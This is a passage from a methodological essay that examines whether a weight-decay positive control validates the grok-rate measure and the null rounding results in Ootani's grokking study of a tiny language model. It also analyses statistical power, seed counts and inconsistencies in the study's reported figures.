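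The evidence for the best weight decay value is weaker. Manir and Rupa report that 5.0 worked best for their transformer, but it was the highest value they tried, and they based the choice on three seeds per setting. When they ran five seeds at 5.0, the average delay was 50,800 steps, the same as with five seeds at 1.0.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also shows a rise and a fall, in networks trained on addition modulo 31 with five seeds per setting. At a weight decay of 0.01, the runs could not fit their training data, and the paper excludes them. A study that uses the grok-rate has to count such runs as failures, or it will miss the fall.

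| Study | Network and optimizer | Too little decay | Most or all runs grok | Too much decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Transformer, AdamW | 0 | 0.1 to 1.0 | Not tested |
| Verma, addition sweep | Transformer, AdamW | Below about 0.016 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 10 |
| Manir and Rupa | Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0.1 to 5.0 | None found |
| Manir and Rupa | Perceptron, SGD | 0.00005 or less | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.002 |
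| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | Adam | 0 | 0.0001 to 0.003 | 0.01 |

(SGD, stochastic gradient descent, moves the weights directly down the slope of the training error. Adam and AdamW rescale the step for each weight.)

### Why the shape carries over and the number does not

A weight decay of 0.01 was too weak for Manir and Rupa's transformer to grok within 400,000 steps. The same value was too strong for the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which failed to learn their training data. Anyone who took a weight decay that works in one of these set-ups and used it in the other would fail to reproduce the well-known effect.

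Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, help explain this. They trained 7,560 perceptrons on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. Every run used the same seed, so the results map the phases in detail but give no success rates. At weak decay, the boundary between memorization and grokking follows the product of learning rate and weight decay, $\eta\lambda$. This fits the formula for the delay, in which the two appear only as that product. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the decay needed to grok within the same number of steps.

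Above the upper limit, weight decay prevents fitting because the shrinkage, $\eta\lambda w$, exceeds the correction, $\eta u$. The learning rate $\eta$ multiplies both, so it cancels, and the limit lies at nearly the same weight decay over a wide range of learning rates on the map. A longer run or a higher learning rate therefore moves the lower boundary but leaves the upper one roughly in place. A map of 1,890 small transformers had a similar overall structure.

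The effect of weight decay also depends on the architecture, the model's size and the task. At a decay of 0.03, Verma found that none of ten perceptrons grokked, compared with two of ten LSTMs and all ten Mamba networks (both are architectures for processing sequences). At a decay of 1.0, Verma's transformers with 0.82 million parameters grokked reliably, while those with 85 million collapsed. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), the phase diagrams for powers $x^y$ modulo $m$ changed as $m$ increased from 97 to 1997. The settings that led to memorization eventually disappeared, and comprehension became common.

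All these networks still need enough time for decay to act and weights large enough to fit the data. There is therefore reason to expect a new model to fail at both extremes too, provided the run is short enough that weak decay acts too slowly and the sweep includes decay that is too strong. Verma advises researchers to recalibrate weight decay for each architecture. In a positive control, though, recalibration gives the researcher some freedom. Widening the range of decays until a peak appears makes for a weaker test than fixing the range, the length of training and the success criterion beforehand.

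### Is weight decay a good choice?

A good known effect is one that independent groups have found repeatedly, in a setting close to the new one. There should be a reason to expect its direction, and preferably it should raise the outcome in some conditions and lower it in others. At least some of the evidence should come from a different measure. The main alternative for Ootani was coverage.

The rise with weight decay is well replicated. Since 2022, several groups have found that decay speeds up grokking or makes it possible, in transformers and in simpler networks. Fewer studies show the fall. When Ootani's paper appeared in July 2026, the grok-rate evidence for the fall was mainly Manir and Rupa's three-seed sweep from March and the collapse that Verma reported in May. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* and *Grokking Can Be Steered* came out later. The effect of coverage is at least as well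 established as that of weight decay. Power and colleagues found that, when training used 25% to 30% of the data, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%.

Theory also predicts the effect of coverage more precisely. *Towards Understanding Grokking* considers a simple network that represents each number by a position and adds the positions. Since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, a network that has learned both sums must place the numbers so that the positions of 1 and 4 have the same total as those of 2 and 3. Each pair of training sums with the same answer thus gives an equation that the positions must satisfy. With enough equations, the numbers have to lie evenly spaced along a line, and the network then also gets unseen sums right. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that this transition would occur at about 40% coverage, and it did in trained networks.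 This threshold also differs between setups. For transformers adding modulo 113, *Omnigrok* reports a critical coverage of about 25%.

Weight decay has an advantage as a positive control because increasing it first raises the grok-rate and then lowers it. With too little decay, the network fits the training data but fails on held-out data, and with too much, it fails on both. If a programming error made the evaluation score the training examples instead of the held-out ones, the grok-rate would be high at low decay and fall at high decay, and the missing rise would reveal the error. A rise with coverage is easier to produce by mistake. If the researcher accidentally tested on all the pairs, a network that had only memorized would score roughly the fraction of pairs it trained on, plus a few lucky guesses, so accuracy would rise with coverage even if the network never generalized.

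Ootani's transformer has 11,856 parameters, far fewer than those of Power and colleagues, Xu or Verma. Size alone probably doesn't matter much, because the perceptrons of Pracher and colleagues have only 17,664 weights and show the same pattern. A larger difference is that Ootani starts from a network already trained on ordinary text, while the earlier experiments mostly start from random weights. *Omnigrok* gives two reasons why this could matter. It suggests that earlier training may reduce grokking, because the network no longer has to learn its representations from scratch. In its toy experiment, networks that started with small weights also generalized quickly regardless of weight decay. If the effect had not appeared in Ootani's model, the cause might therefore have been the new setting rather than a fault in the measurement.

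*Omnigrok* contains no grok-rates, which is partly a strength. If earlier grok-rates were the only evidence for the effect, a flaw common to all of them could produce both the known effect and its reproduction. The check would then be circular, a problem Collins called the experimenters' regress. The evidence from 2022 consists of delays, losses, phases and the number of examples needed, which different groups measured with different programs. Most of these measures still use accuracy on held-out examples, so they are not completely independent of the grok-rate, but they do not depend on Ootani's threshold or on counting seeds.

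Coverage also meets this condition and would have made a reasonable second control. Its main drawback is that Ootani also set out to measure its effect. On one task, $(a \cdot b + c \cdot d)$ modulo 10, the grok-rate rose from zero in five at 10% coverage to five in five at 40%, and Ootani presents where such thresholds fall as a finding. If coverage had been the only positive control, an unexpected threshold could have been either a discovery about the task or the result of a fault in the grok-rate. The study was not trying to discover the effect of weight decay, so Ootani could use that effect to check the grok-rate.

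## A grokking study that checks its success rate with weight decay

Ootani studied how often a very small network groks (the grok-rate) and how factors such as the coverage, the task and how the computer rounds its sums affect that rate. To check the grok-rate itself, Ootani compared four values of weight decay.

### The model, the task and the criterion

All runs start from Glimmer-1-Base, a language model with 11,856 parameters that its developer, CompactAI, trained on 500,000 tokens (word fragments) of educational web text. It is useless as a language model, and its model card, *Glimmer-1-Base*, lists a score of 25.46% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. Ootani chose it because a researcher can inspect every weight and complete hundreds of runs. A typical run took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor and 162 seconds on a graphics card.

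The weight-decay control uses addition modulo 10, with each sum written as text such as "7+5=". The network trains on 80 of the 100 pairs of digits (80% coverage) and is tested on the other 20. The seed sets which pairs are held out and the order of the training examples, but not the initial weights, because every run loads the same released model.

Training lasts at most 1,200 to 1,500 passes through the 80 examples in batches of 16, or 6,000 to 7,500 steps. A run succeeds if its best held-out accuracy reaches 0.70, or 14 of the 20 pairs. At a weight decay of 0.1, held-out accuracy typically stayed near 10% for several hundred passes, then rose sharply somewhere between about 320 and 760 passes, depending on the seed. Training accuracy was at most a few tenths higher. The long delay that gave grokking its name has almost disappeared at this scale, so the grok-rate mainly measures whether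 a run generalizes at all.

Ootani reports success rates because single-seed results had suggested three striking effects that did not survive further checks. Two were apparent hardware effects that vanished when Ootani compared many seeds. The third was a task that seemed too hard for the model. All ten seeds failed at about 8% coverage, which is below the threshold for that task, so running more seeds at that setting would hardly have helped.

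The numerical environment also needs to be held constant, because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can grow until one run generalizes and an otherwise identical run does not. Ootani therefore kept the device and the processor's thread count constant within each experiment, and ran all the sweeps on an ordinary processor at 32-bit precision.

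### The rise and the fall

| Weight decay | Grok-rate | 95% Wilson interval | Mean best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% (2 of 10) | 6% to 51% | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 14% to 44%, if 8 of 30 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 90% (9 of 10) | 60% to 98% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0% (0 of 10) | 0% to 28% | 0.02 |

The grok-rate rises and then falls, as the mechanism in *Omnigrok* predicts. Is ten seeds per setting enough to establish this? The McNemar test needs each seed's outcome under both conditions, and Ootani prints only totals for this sweep, but Fisher's exact test works from totals. With no decay and a decay of 0.1 taken together, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. If decay made no difference, every way of distributing the 11 successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these arrangements that are at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction:

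$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{2}\binom{10}{9} + \binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{10}}{\binom{20}{11}} = \frac{920}{167{,}960} \approx 0.005$$

For the fall from nine successes to none, the same test gives about 0.0001.

Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.01 makes almost no difference. The grok-rate is seven points higher and the mean best accuracy is 0.02 lower, both well within the noise. This is unsurprising, because at Ootani's learning rate of 0.003, a decay of 0.01 shrinks a weight that receives no correction by only 16% over 6,000 steps. A decay of 0.1 shrinks it by 83%, and a decay of 1.0 halves it every 231 steps. In effect, the sweep has two settings that are too weak, one that works and one that is too strong, so the inverted U depends entirely on the ten runs at 0.1.

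Ootani ran many more seeds at two of these settings to study rounding. At a decay of 0.01, 74 of 300 runs grokked with one processor thread and 81 of 300 with four. At 0.1, 86 of 100 grokked on the ordinary processor. Even with the higher count at 0.01, the difference is 59 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 49 to 66, which is much stronger evidence for the rise than the sweep. The larger experiments did not include a decay of 0 or 1.0, so the evidence for the fall still comes from ten seeds, but the fall is so steep that ten are enough.

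### An impossible percentage

Ootani describes the sweep as having ten seeds per setting, but the success rate at 0.01 is 27%, and ten seeds can only give multiples of 10%. With a stricter threshold of 0.80, the rate is 17%. It takes at least 30 seeds to produce both percentages (eight successes and five), and Ootani refers elsewhere to "the 30-seed grids". The 27% could also come from the 300-seed experiment, since 81 of 300 is exactly 27%. Ootani does not explain the figure, but has released the code and the record of each seed, which should show where it came from.

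A smaller mismatch appears at 0.1, where the table lists 90% but all ten seeds grokked according to a figure caption. If the true rate is 86%, a set of ten seeds will give nine successes about 36% of the time and ten about 22% of the time, so two separate sets could easily differ in this way. The control still holds despite both discrepancies, because the larger experiments give similar rates at both settings, but the discrepancies make it harder to tell which runs belong to the sweep.

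### Did the last networks learn anything?

A network that guesses among ten digits should get 10% right. At a weight decay of 1.0, the mean best accuracy was 2%, or about four correct answers out of 200 across the ten runs.

The figure is an average of best scores, which makes it even odder. If a network guessed afresh at each of 100 evaluations, its best score out of 20 would average about 0.30. The failed runs without weight decay scored close to that. The overall mean was 0.42 with two successes, so the other eight runs must have averaged about 0.3.

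One explanation is that each network at 1.0 gave the same answer to every question. Every digit is the correct answer to exactly ten of the 100 pairs, so the most common answer in the 80 training pairs is the least common in the 20 held-out pairs. In about 69% of random splits, at least one digit is missing from the held-out answers, so a network that always gives the most common training answer scores zero. In nearly all other splits, it scores 1 out of 20. Its average score is 1.6%, which rounds to the reported 0.02.

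This problem is already known in statistics. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), on errors in the analysis of brain scans, credits Kohavi (1995) with an extreme case. If the classes are equally common and the researcher holds out one item at a time, a classifier that always picks the most common training label is wrong every time. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the general mechanism, in which removing an item shifts the average of the remaining labels away from that item's label.

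The networks may also have stopped answering with digits. The model chooses among 512 tokens, and one whose weights have shrunk almost to nothing would give the ten digits no more probability than the other tokens. On either explanation, the network failed to learn from its training examples at all, rather than memorizing them and failing to generalize.

A failure to train would fit the upper limit on weight decay that Pracher and colleagues mapped. In the networks that collapsed in Verma's sweep, all the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which inputs to combine, ended up with identical patterns. But Ootani does not report training accuracy at a decay of 1.0, and a very low score alone doesn't prove that training failed. Seed 57, for example, had a best accuracy of 0.00 in one run at a decay of 0.01, which is surely too weak to stop a network from learning. A mean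 of 0.02 over ten seeds is harder to attribute to bad luck.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, avoid the ambiguity by recording the step at which each run reaches 99% training accuracy and the step at which it reaches 95% test accuracy. Three of their transformers with a weight decay of 0.1 and three with 0.3 reached the training threshold but not the test threshold, which shows that these networks memorized the training data.

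The distinction affects how useful the fall in Ootani's sweep is as a check. A failure to train at strong decay agrees with the known effect, but a network that has learned nothing would score badly on almost any measure, including accuracy on its own training examples. The setting at 1.0 works more like a negative control, confirming that the criterion does not count such a network as a success. The rise between 0.01 and 0.1 is a harder test because the networks probably fit their training pairs at both settings, so the grok-rate has to detect a difference that appears only on unseen pairs.

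### Twenty questions and the best score

The 20 held-out pairs are the only pairs the network has not seen, so in one sense the test is complete. A different seed would have held out a different 20, however, and a network that has half learned to add may do well on one set and badly on another. Suppose it has an even chance of getting any unseen pair right. The probability that it scores at least 14 out of 20 at a single evaluation is

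$$\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{60{,}460}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.06$$

The criterion uses the best score of the run, so the network has many chances to pass. The table shows how much difference ten chances make if they are independent.

| Chance of getting a pair right | 14 of 20, one evaluation | 14 of 20, best of ten | 16 of 20, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
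| 0.4 | 0.6% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 45% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 94% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 61% | over 99% | 93% |

Real evaluations are not independent, because the questions stay the same and the network changes only a little from one evaluation to the next. Ten evaluations therefore give it fewer than ten independent chances to reach 14, but a run may include many more than ten. A network that guesses will almost never reach 14, however often it is evaluated, so the risk is limited to networks of middling accuracy.

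Some of Ootani's runs fall near the threshold. To check whether this affected the conclusions, Ootani recalculated every grok-rate with thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80 and still found an inverted U. At 0.80 the four rates are 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%. Two of the ten runs at a decay of 0.1 must therefore have had best scores of 14 or 15 out of 20. They count as having grokked, but even at their best they got a quarter or more of the unseen pairs wrong.

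With the stricter threshold, Fisher's test for two successes in ten against seven in ten gives $p \approx 0.07$, so the difference between no decay and 0.1 would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the 17% at 0.01 means five runs in 30, comparing that setting with 0.1 still gives $p \approx 0.003$. The rise does not depend on the exact cutoff, but the significance of the ten-seed comparison depends on the choice of 0.70.

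All three thresholds use the best score, so the recount cannot show how much of the rate comes from choosing the best moment. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that choosing a checkpoint and scoring it on the same items can inflate its score. *BiasBed* (2022), which tests whether image classifiers rely on texture rather than shape, compared the best epoch on the test images with the epoch that did best on separate validation images. Test accuracy was 1.3 to 11.7 percentage points lower at the epoch chosen on the validation images.

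Large surveys of ordinary benchmarks are more reassuring. Across 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that using the test data to decide when to stop training inflated the average score by only 0.008, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The practice inflated scores in 76% of the datasets. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examined choosing the training settings by their test score. For 35 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. But these results are for average scores. When a rule classifies a score as a success or failure, one extra correct answer can change the classification, and on a 20-question test one answer changes the score by five percentage points.

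The best score also counts networks that learn to generalize and later lose the ability. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs at weight decays from 0.1 to 2.0, and 16 of them still generalized at the end. In one of the other four, test accuracy had fallen to 0.46.

Something similar may have happened in Ootani's study. In a later experiment, one network multiplies and passes its results to another, which adds them. The adding network trains on 80 pairs, the same number as in the weight-decay sweep. In a plot of the results at a decay of 0.1, Ootani identifies only two of the ten seeds, 1 and 9, as having an adder that "genuinely generalized". For seed 8, accuracy was 97% on sums the adder had trained on and 10% on the rest. Yet in the sweep, nine runs in ten at this decay met the success criterion. If the later experiment used the final version of each adder, part of the gap could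 be due to adders that generalized during training and then lost that ability. The two experiments may also have used different seeds or splits, and the paper does not discuss the difference.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* splits the evaluation items into halves, selects a checkpoint on one half and scores it on the other. This works for larger tests but would be awkward for Ootani's, because splitting the held-out pairs would leave ten for selection and ten for scoring. Mehendale and Chopra use the final test accuracy and require 95%, so they don't have to choose when to measure it. Ootani could easily have reported the final accuracy next to the best one, which would have shown how often the two differ.

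### Which links the control tested

The control rules out several ordinary mistakes. If the weight-decay option had not reached the optimizer, runs with the same seed in a fixed numerical environment would have given the same result at every setting. The rise in the success rate from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten also makes it unlikely that the program scored the training pairs by mistake. That rise could not have occurred if the threshold had been so low that every trained network passed, or so high that none did.

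The control is a much weaker check on the choice of checkpoint, because a rate that is somewhat too high at every setting can still rise and fall in the right places. It is therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for the figures themselves. Ootani's 90% also would not apply at another weight decay. As Ootani points out, the same model on the same task groks two or three times in ten at one weight decay and nine times in ten at another, so a grok-rate means little unless the weight decay is stated with it.

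Ootani ran the control only on the addition of two digits. The main findings about coverage come from the tasks with four inputs, which have 10,000 possible input combinations and a fixed test sample of 1,000. On a test of that size, a network with a true accuracy of 0.5 has practically no chance of scoring 0.70 by luck. The control therefore tested the grok-rate where the test was noisiest, which makes its success more impressive. But the larger tasks use different sampling code, and an error there would have gone unnoticed.

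Finally, the control did not test the paired comparison. It compares total success rates between settings, so mismatched seeds would hardly have affected it. The rounding experiments depend on matching runs by seed, and an error in that matching could have changed how many seeds appeared to switch between success and failure while leaving the inverted U intact.

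## Does the weight-decay check make the study's null results believable?

Ootani ran the weight-decay control partly to defend two null results. Small changes in how the computer rounds its sums altered many individual runs but did not detectably change the grok-rate. This could be because the grok-rate is too insensitive to show a change. Ootani argues that because the grok-rate did change with weight decay, a null elsewhere can be read "as genuinely null rather than as measurement insensitivity".

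The weight-decay check only partly supports the null results. Weight decay moved the grok-rate by about 70 percentage points, whereas the null results concern shifts of a few points, and an experiment can easily detect a large shift and still miss a small one.

### One thread or four, processor or graphics card

A processor can divide a calculation among several parallel threads. Ootani trained networks on addition modulo 10 with one, four and 16 threads, using the same 300 seeds each time. Four and 16 threads gave identical results on every seed, and the final weights matched to the last bit on the one seed where Ootani compared them, so the useful comparison is between one thread and four. Ootani also used 100 seeds to compare an ordinary processor with a graphics card, which adds numbers in a different order. Ootani switched off the card's lower-precision mode so that only the order differed.

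| | One thread, then four | Processor, then graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Grok-rate | 74 of 300, then 81 of 300 | 86 of 100, then 85 of 100 |
| Seeds that grokked only under the first condition | 21 | 10 |
| Seeds that grokked only under the second condition | 28 | 9 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| 95% interval for the difference, first minus second | −6.9 to +2.2 points | −7.8 to +9.8 points |

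The outcome changed with the thread count for 49 of 300 seeds and with the device for 19 of 100. Some changes were extreme. Seed 57's best held-out accuracy was 0.80 under one thread count and 0.00 under the other, and seed 132's went from 0.25 to 1.00.

### How rounding can decide a run

The number of threads matters because it changes the order in which the computer adds and rounds. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1000, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A single thread adding from left to right gets 1000.4, rounds it to 1000, and does the same twice more, so its total is 1000. Two threads that take two numbers each get 1000 and 0.8, which add up to 1000.8 and round to 1001. At 32-bit precision the errors are far smaller, around one part in ten million, but they can build up because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity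 on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) describes this buildup for repeated calculations in general.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how fast such a difference grows. They trained an image classifier twice, changing one initial weight the second time by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%.

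They also trained 100 networks that were identical except for small rounding differences from a graphics-card library. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 points, yet pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.5% of the test images. Giving each network different initial weights produced almost the same figures, 0.23 points and 10.7%.

Ootani's results follow this pattern, in which rounding changes the outcomes of individual runs but leaves the total number of successes about the same. That makes the nulls more plausible, since there is no obvious reason why adding numbers in a different order would favour success over failure. However, some numerical faults do push runs towards the same outcome. Ootani mentions softmax collapse, which Prieto and colleagues reported in 2025, as an example.

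The timing of the disturbance may also matter. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen saw a slower decline, with runs varying almost as much when the differences began after 50 of 500 passes as when they began at the start. Ootani's runs had different thread counts from the first step, so we would expect flips on either account.

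### A 70-point effect and a five-point effect

Even if sertraline had beaten the placebo in the St John's wort trial, that would not have shown that the trial could detect an effect a tenth as large. The weight-decay control has the same limit, and with ten seeds per setting the limit is severe. As with the stricter threshold, a rise from two successes in ten to seven in ten misses the 0.05 level on Fisher's test ($p \approx 0.07$). A rise from two to eight gives

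$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{10}+\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{2}\binom{10}{8}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{4{,}252}{184{,}756} \approx 0.02$$

If one setting has two successes in ten, the other's success rate has to be at least 60 percentage points higher for the difference to be significant. If the true success rates were 20% and 30%, a comparison of this size would show a significant difference only about 2% of the time.

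An experiment can pass a positive control and still miss a real difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four others in a noisy environment, using five seeds per method, and found no significant difference. With fifteen seeds, the new method beat each of the others with $p < 0.002$. A later simulation estimated that the test had a 33% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference with five seeds and an 84% chance with fifteen. A positive control with a very large effect could still have passed at five seeds, because the rank test that the study used gives $p = 2/252 \approx 0.008$ when all five scores under one condition exceed all five under the other.

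The size of the effect sought therefore matters as much as whether the control passed. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains every model from three seeds and notes that so few can rule out only a large effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares the effect its test could detect with the effect that training language models on their own answers produced. The test had an 80% chance of detecting that a model had learned to solve a previously unsolved problem if the model now solved it in 2.4% of attempts. But the highest rate that self-training produced on any such problem was 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

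Ootani's null results rest on far more than ten seeds. With 49 changed pairs, a split of 32 to 17, or a shift of 5 points among 300 seeds, would have reached the 0.05 level. If about the same share of seeds changed, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about 6.5 points. Ootani calls the test well powered, which is fair for shifts of that size, but it would detect a true shift of 2.3 points, the observed difference, only about one time in six.

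The device comparison is weaker. Its 19 changed pairs would have had to split 15 to 4, a difference of 11 points, to show an effect, and it had an 80% chance of detecting a true shift only if that shift was about 12 points. It could easily have missed a drop in the grok-rate from 86% to 79% caused by the graphics card.

These figures depend only on the number of pairs and how many of them changed, so they would be the same if Ootani had never run the weight-decay sweep.

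### What the control adds

The intervals account for chance but are valid only if the measurement works. If a programming error had given every network the same label, all 300 pairs would have agreed, and the interval would have been narrow and centered on zero. The weight-decay control rules out this sort of failure. It used the same task and criterion as the rounding comparisons and differed from them mainly in the size and kind of the effect.

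The flips strengthen Ootani's case. If the thread-count option were not connected to anything, the success rate would also stay the same, but every seed would give the same result twice, and Ootani found 49 that did not. The agreement between four and 16 threads suggests that a seed repeats exactly when the order of addition stays the same, so the flips between one and four threads are unlikely to come from some other source of randomness.

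Flips alone would not make the null results believable, because a criterion that labelled runs at random would also produce many flips without changing the total. The weight-decay check rules this out, because random labels would not vary with weight decay.

The number of flips can also show how much a seed still determines after the change. If the runs with four threads had nothing to do with the runs with one, the number of seeds expected to change would be

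$$300 \times (0.247 \times 0.730 + 0.270 \times 0.753) \approx 115$$

Only 49 seeds flipped, so the seed still had a strong influence, and the matching of seeds evidently worked. In the device experiment, about 25 seeds in 100 would have flipped if the runs were unrelated, and Ootani found that 19 did. Switching devices therefore came much closer to having the same effect as drawing a new seed. Ootani nevertheless treats the two experiments as showing a similar pattern, because 16% of seeds flipped in the first and 19% in the second.

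Pairing therefore gained little in the device experiment. Its interval extends 8.8 points to either side, compared with about 9.8 for 100 unrelated runs on each device. Some of the 19 flips may not be due to the switch, because a graphics card can add numbers in a different order from one session to the next. *Grokking on modular addition*, a set of published training runs, describes two runs with identical settings, seed and data split that both generalized but learned different internal solutions, one built on four frequencies and the other on five. The page attributes the difference to the order of addition. Running the same 100 seeds twice on the card would show how many flips come from the card.

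### Designing a ten-point control

A control that matched the null results better would use a weight-decay step expected to move the grok-rate by about ten points. In the rounding experiments, the grok-rates at weight decays of 0.01 and 0.1 were about 26% and 86%. To estimate the rates in between, suppose that the log-odds of success, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, rise linearly with the logarithm of weight decay. The log-odds rise by 2.86, from −1.05 to 1.82, when the decay increases tenfold. Moving from 26% to 36% takes a rise of 0.47, so the decay must grow by a factor of $10^{0.47/2.86} \approx 1.5$, to about 0.015. Over 6,000 steps, this would shrink a weight that receives no correction by 24% instead of 16%.

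This estimate is rough. Ootani's grok-rate hardly rose between weight decays of zero and 0.01, so the curve may still be nearly flat at 0.015. Verma fitted the same kind of curve to 210 runs at 13 weight decays and estimated that half the runs should grok at 0.0158. The 95% interval, from 0.0109 to 0.0200, is wider than the proposed step. For other architectures, the halfway point ranged from 0.0144 to 0.0511. A researcher would need to run a pilot on the model being studied, use it to choose the step, and then run the control on new seeds.

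How many seeds would the control need? Let $\delta$ be the expected change in the success rate and $\psi$ the share of seeds whose outcome differs between the two settings. For a paired comparison at the 0.05 level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of seeds is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

*Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses this formula to plan a comparison of two screening tests on the same patients. The result depends heavily on $\psi$. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, $\psi$ cannot be smaller than $\delta$ or larger than its value when the two outcomes are unrelated. For rates of 25% and 35%, that upper limit is $0.25 \times 0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.75 = 0.425$.

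| Share of seeds that flip | Seeds for a rise from 25% to 35% | Seeds for a rise from 25% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, as in the thread comparison | About 125 | About 500 |
| 25% | About 195 | About 780 |
| As many as for unrelated runs (40% to 43%) | About 330 | About 1,250 |

The first row is probably too optimistic. Changing the weight decay disturbs a run at least as much as rounding does, so some seeds would flip from success to failure even as the overall success rate rose. The control should therefore allow for 330 seeds at each setting, which would take about six hours of computing per setting at 67 seconds a run. Even then, it would miss the effect by chance one time in five. Reducing that to one in twenty could take about 550 seeds per setting.

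*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of around ten seeds to estimate how much paired results vary. That number is reasonable for a measure such as running time but too small for a success rate. If two of ten seeds flip, the Wilson interval for $\psi$ runs from 6% to 51%, which covers every row of the table. Ten flips in 50 seeds would narrow it to 11–33%.

The number of pairs needed also depends on the choice of test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that the exact test is too conservative. In their calculations, detecting a 25-point difference with 80% power took an average of 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For Ootani's thread comparison, the mid-p value is about 0.32 instead of 0.39,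 so the result is null with either test.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) reports seed counts of the same order for a different task. The study trains agents with and without memory to find an object in a small grid, and labels each run by whether the agent acquired the task. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of successful seeds would take 93 paired seeds, and a five-point difference would take 369. These counts are lower than most of those in the table, largely because the agents without memory never acquired the task, so only one side of the comparison varied. Comparing the agents' final success at the task instead of the yes-or-no label would take 11 seeds for a ten-point gap.

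A continuous score can need far fewer seeds than a success rate when it varies little between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that 16 seeds per setting are enough to detect a five-point gain when the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points. A single success or failure at a rate of 25% has a standard deviation of 43 points. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a five-point change in a success rate can take more than a thousand. Ootani could have compared mean best accuracy alongside the grok-rate, but this might not reduce the number of seeds much, since a seed's accuracy can change by 0.75 or more when its run switches between success and failure.

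A control with a ten-point effect would also test the paired comparison, which the original control did not. But passing it would not show that the experiment can detect a two-point shift. A control for a shift that small would need thousands of seeds, so for such shifts the interval from the null experiment is more useful than any control that is practical to run.

### The three stories Ootani withdrew

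Two of the three striking results that Ootani withdrew concerned hardware. In one, changing the thread count seemed to cut the grok-rate from 95% to 55%. In the other, the rate was 45% on a graphics card and 95% on the processor. Ootani calls these figures grok-rates but also says that each result came from one seed, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. They are more likely to be held-out accuracies, because 95%, 55% and 45% correspond to 19, 11 and 9 correct answers out of 20.

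Repeated seeds revealed both of these errors. Of the 74 seeds that grokked with one thread, 21 failed with four, so a researcher who retried one successful seed with four threads had a 28% chance of seeing it fail. Slightly more than 21 of the 300 seeds failed with one thread but grokked with four. The weight-decay control did not help find the errors, because it would have passed whether or not the hardware mattered.

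The third story, that the network could not learn $(a \cdot b + c \cdot d)$ modulo 10, was based on the ten seeds that failed at about 8% coverage. In the abstract, Ootani attributes all three stories to the choice of seed, but that does not explain a result that was the same for ten seeds. Changing the settings overturned this story, since the same network learned the task almost perfectly at 40% coverage and, Ootani writes, also grokked with higher weight decay. The weight-decay sweep may have helped here as an ordinary experiment, because it showed that the decay used in the original test was a poor choice.

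This case complicates the idea that a null result is believable because the control passed. The grok-rate was sensitive enough and correctly recorded ten failures. The mistake was to conclude that a network that fails at one coverage and weight decay will fail at others. The thread-count result is limited in the same way, since it comes from one task at one weight decay, in a network with fewer than 12,000 parameters. Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are as sensitive to rounding.

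## A web agent that reinforcement learning did not improve

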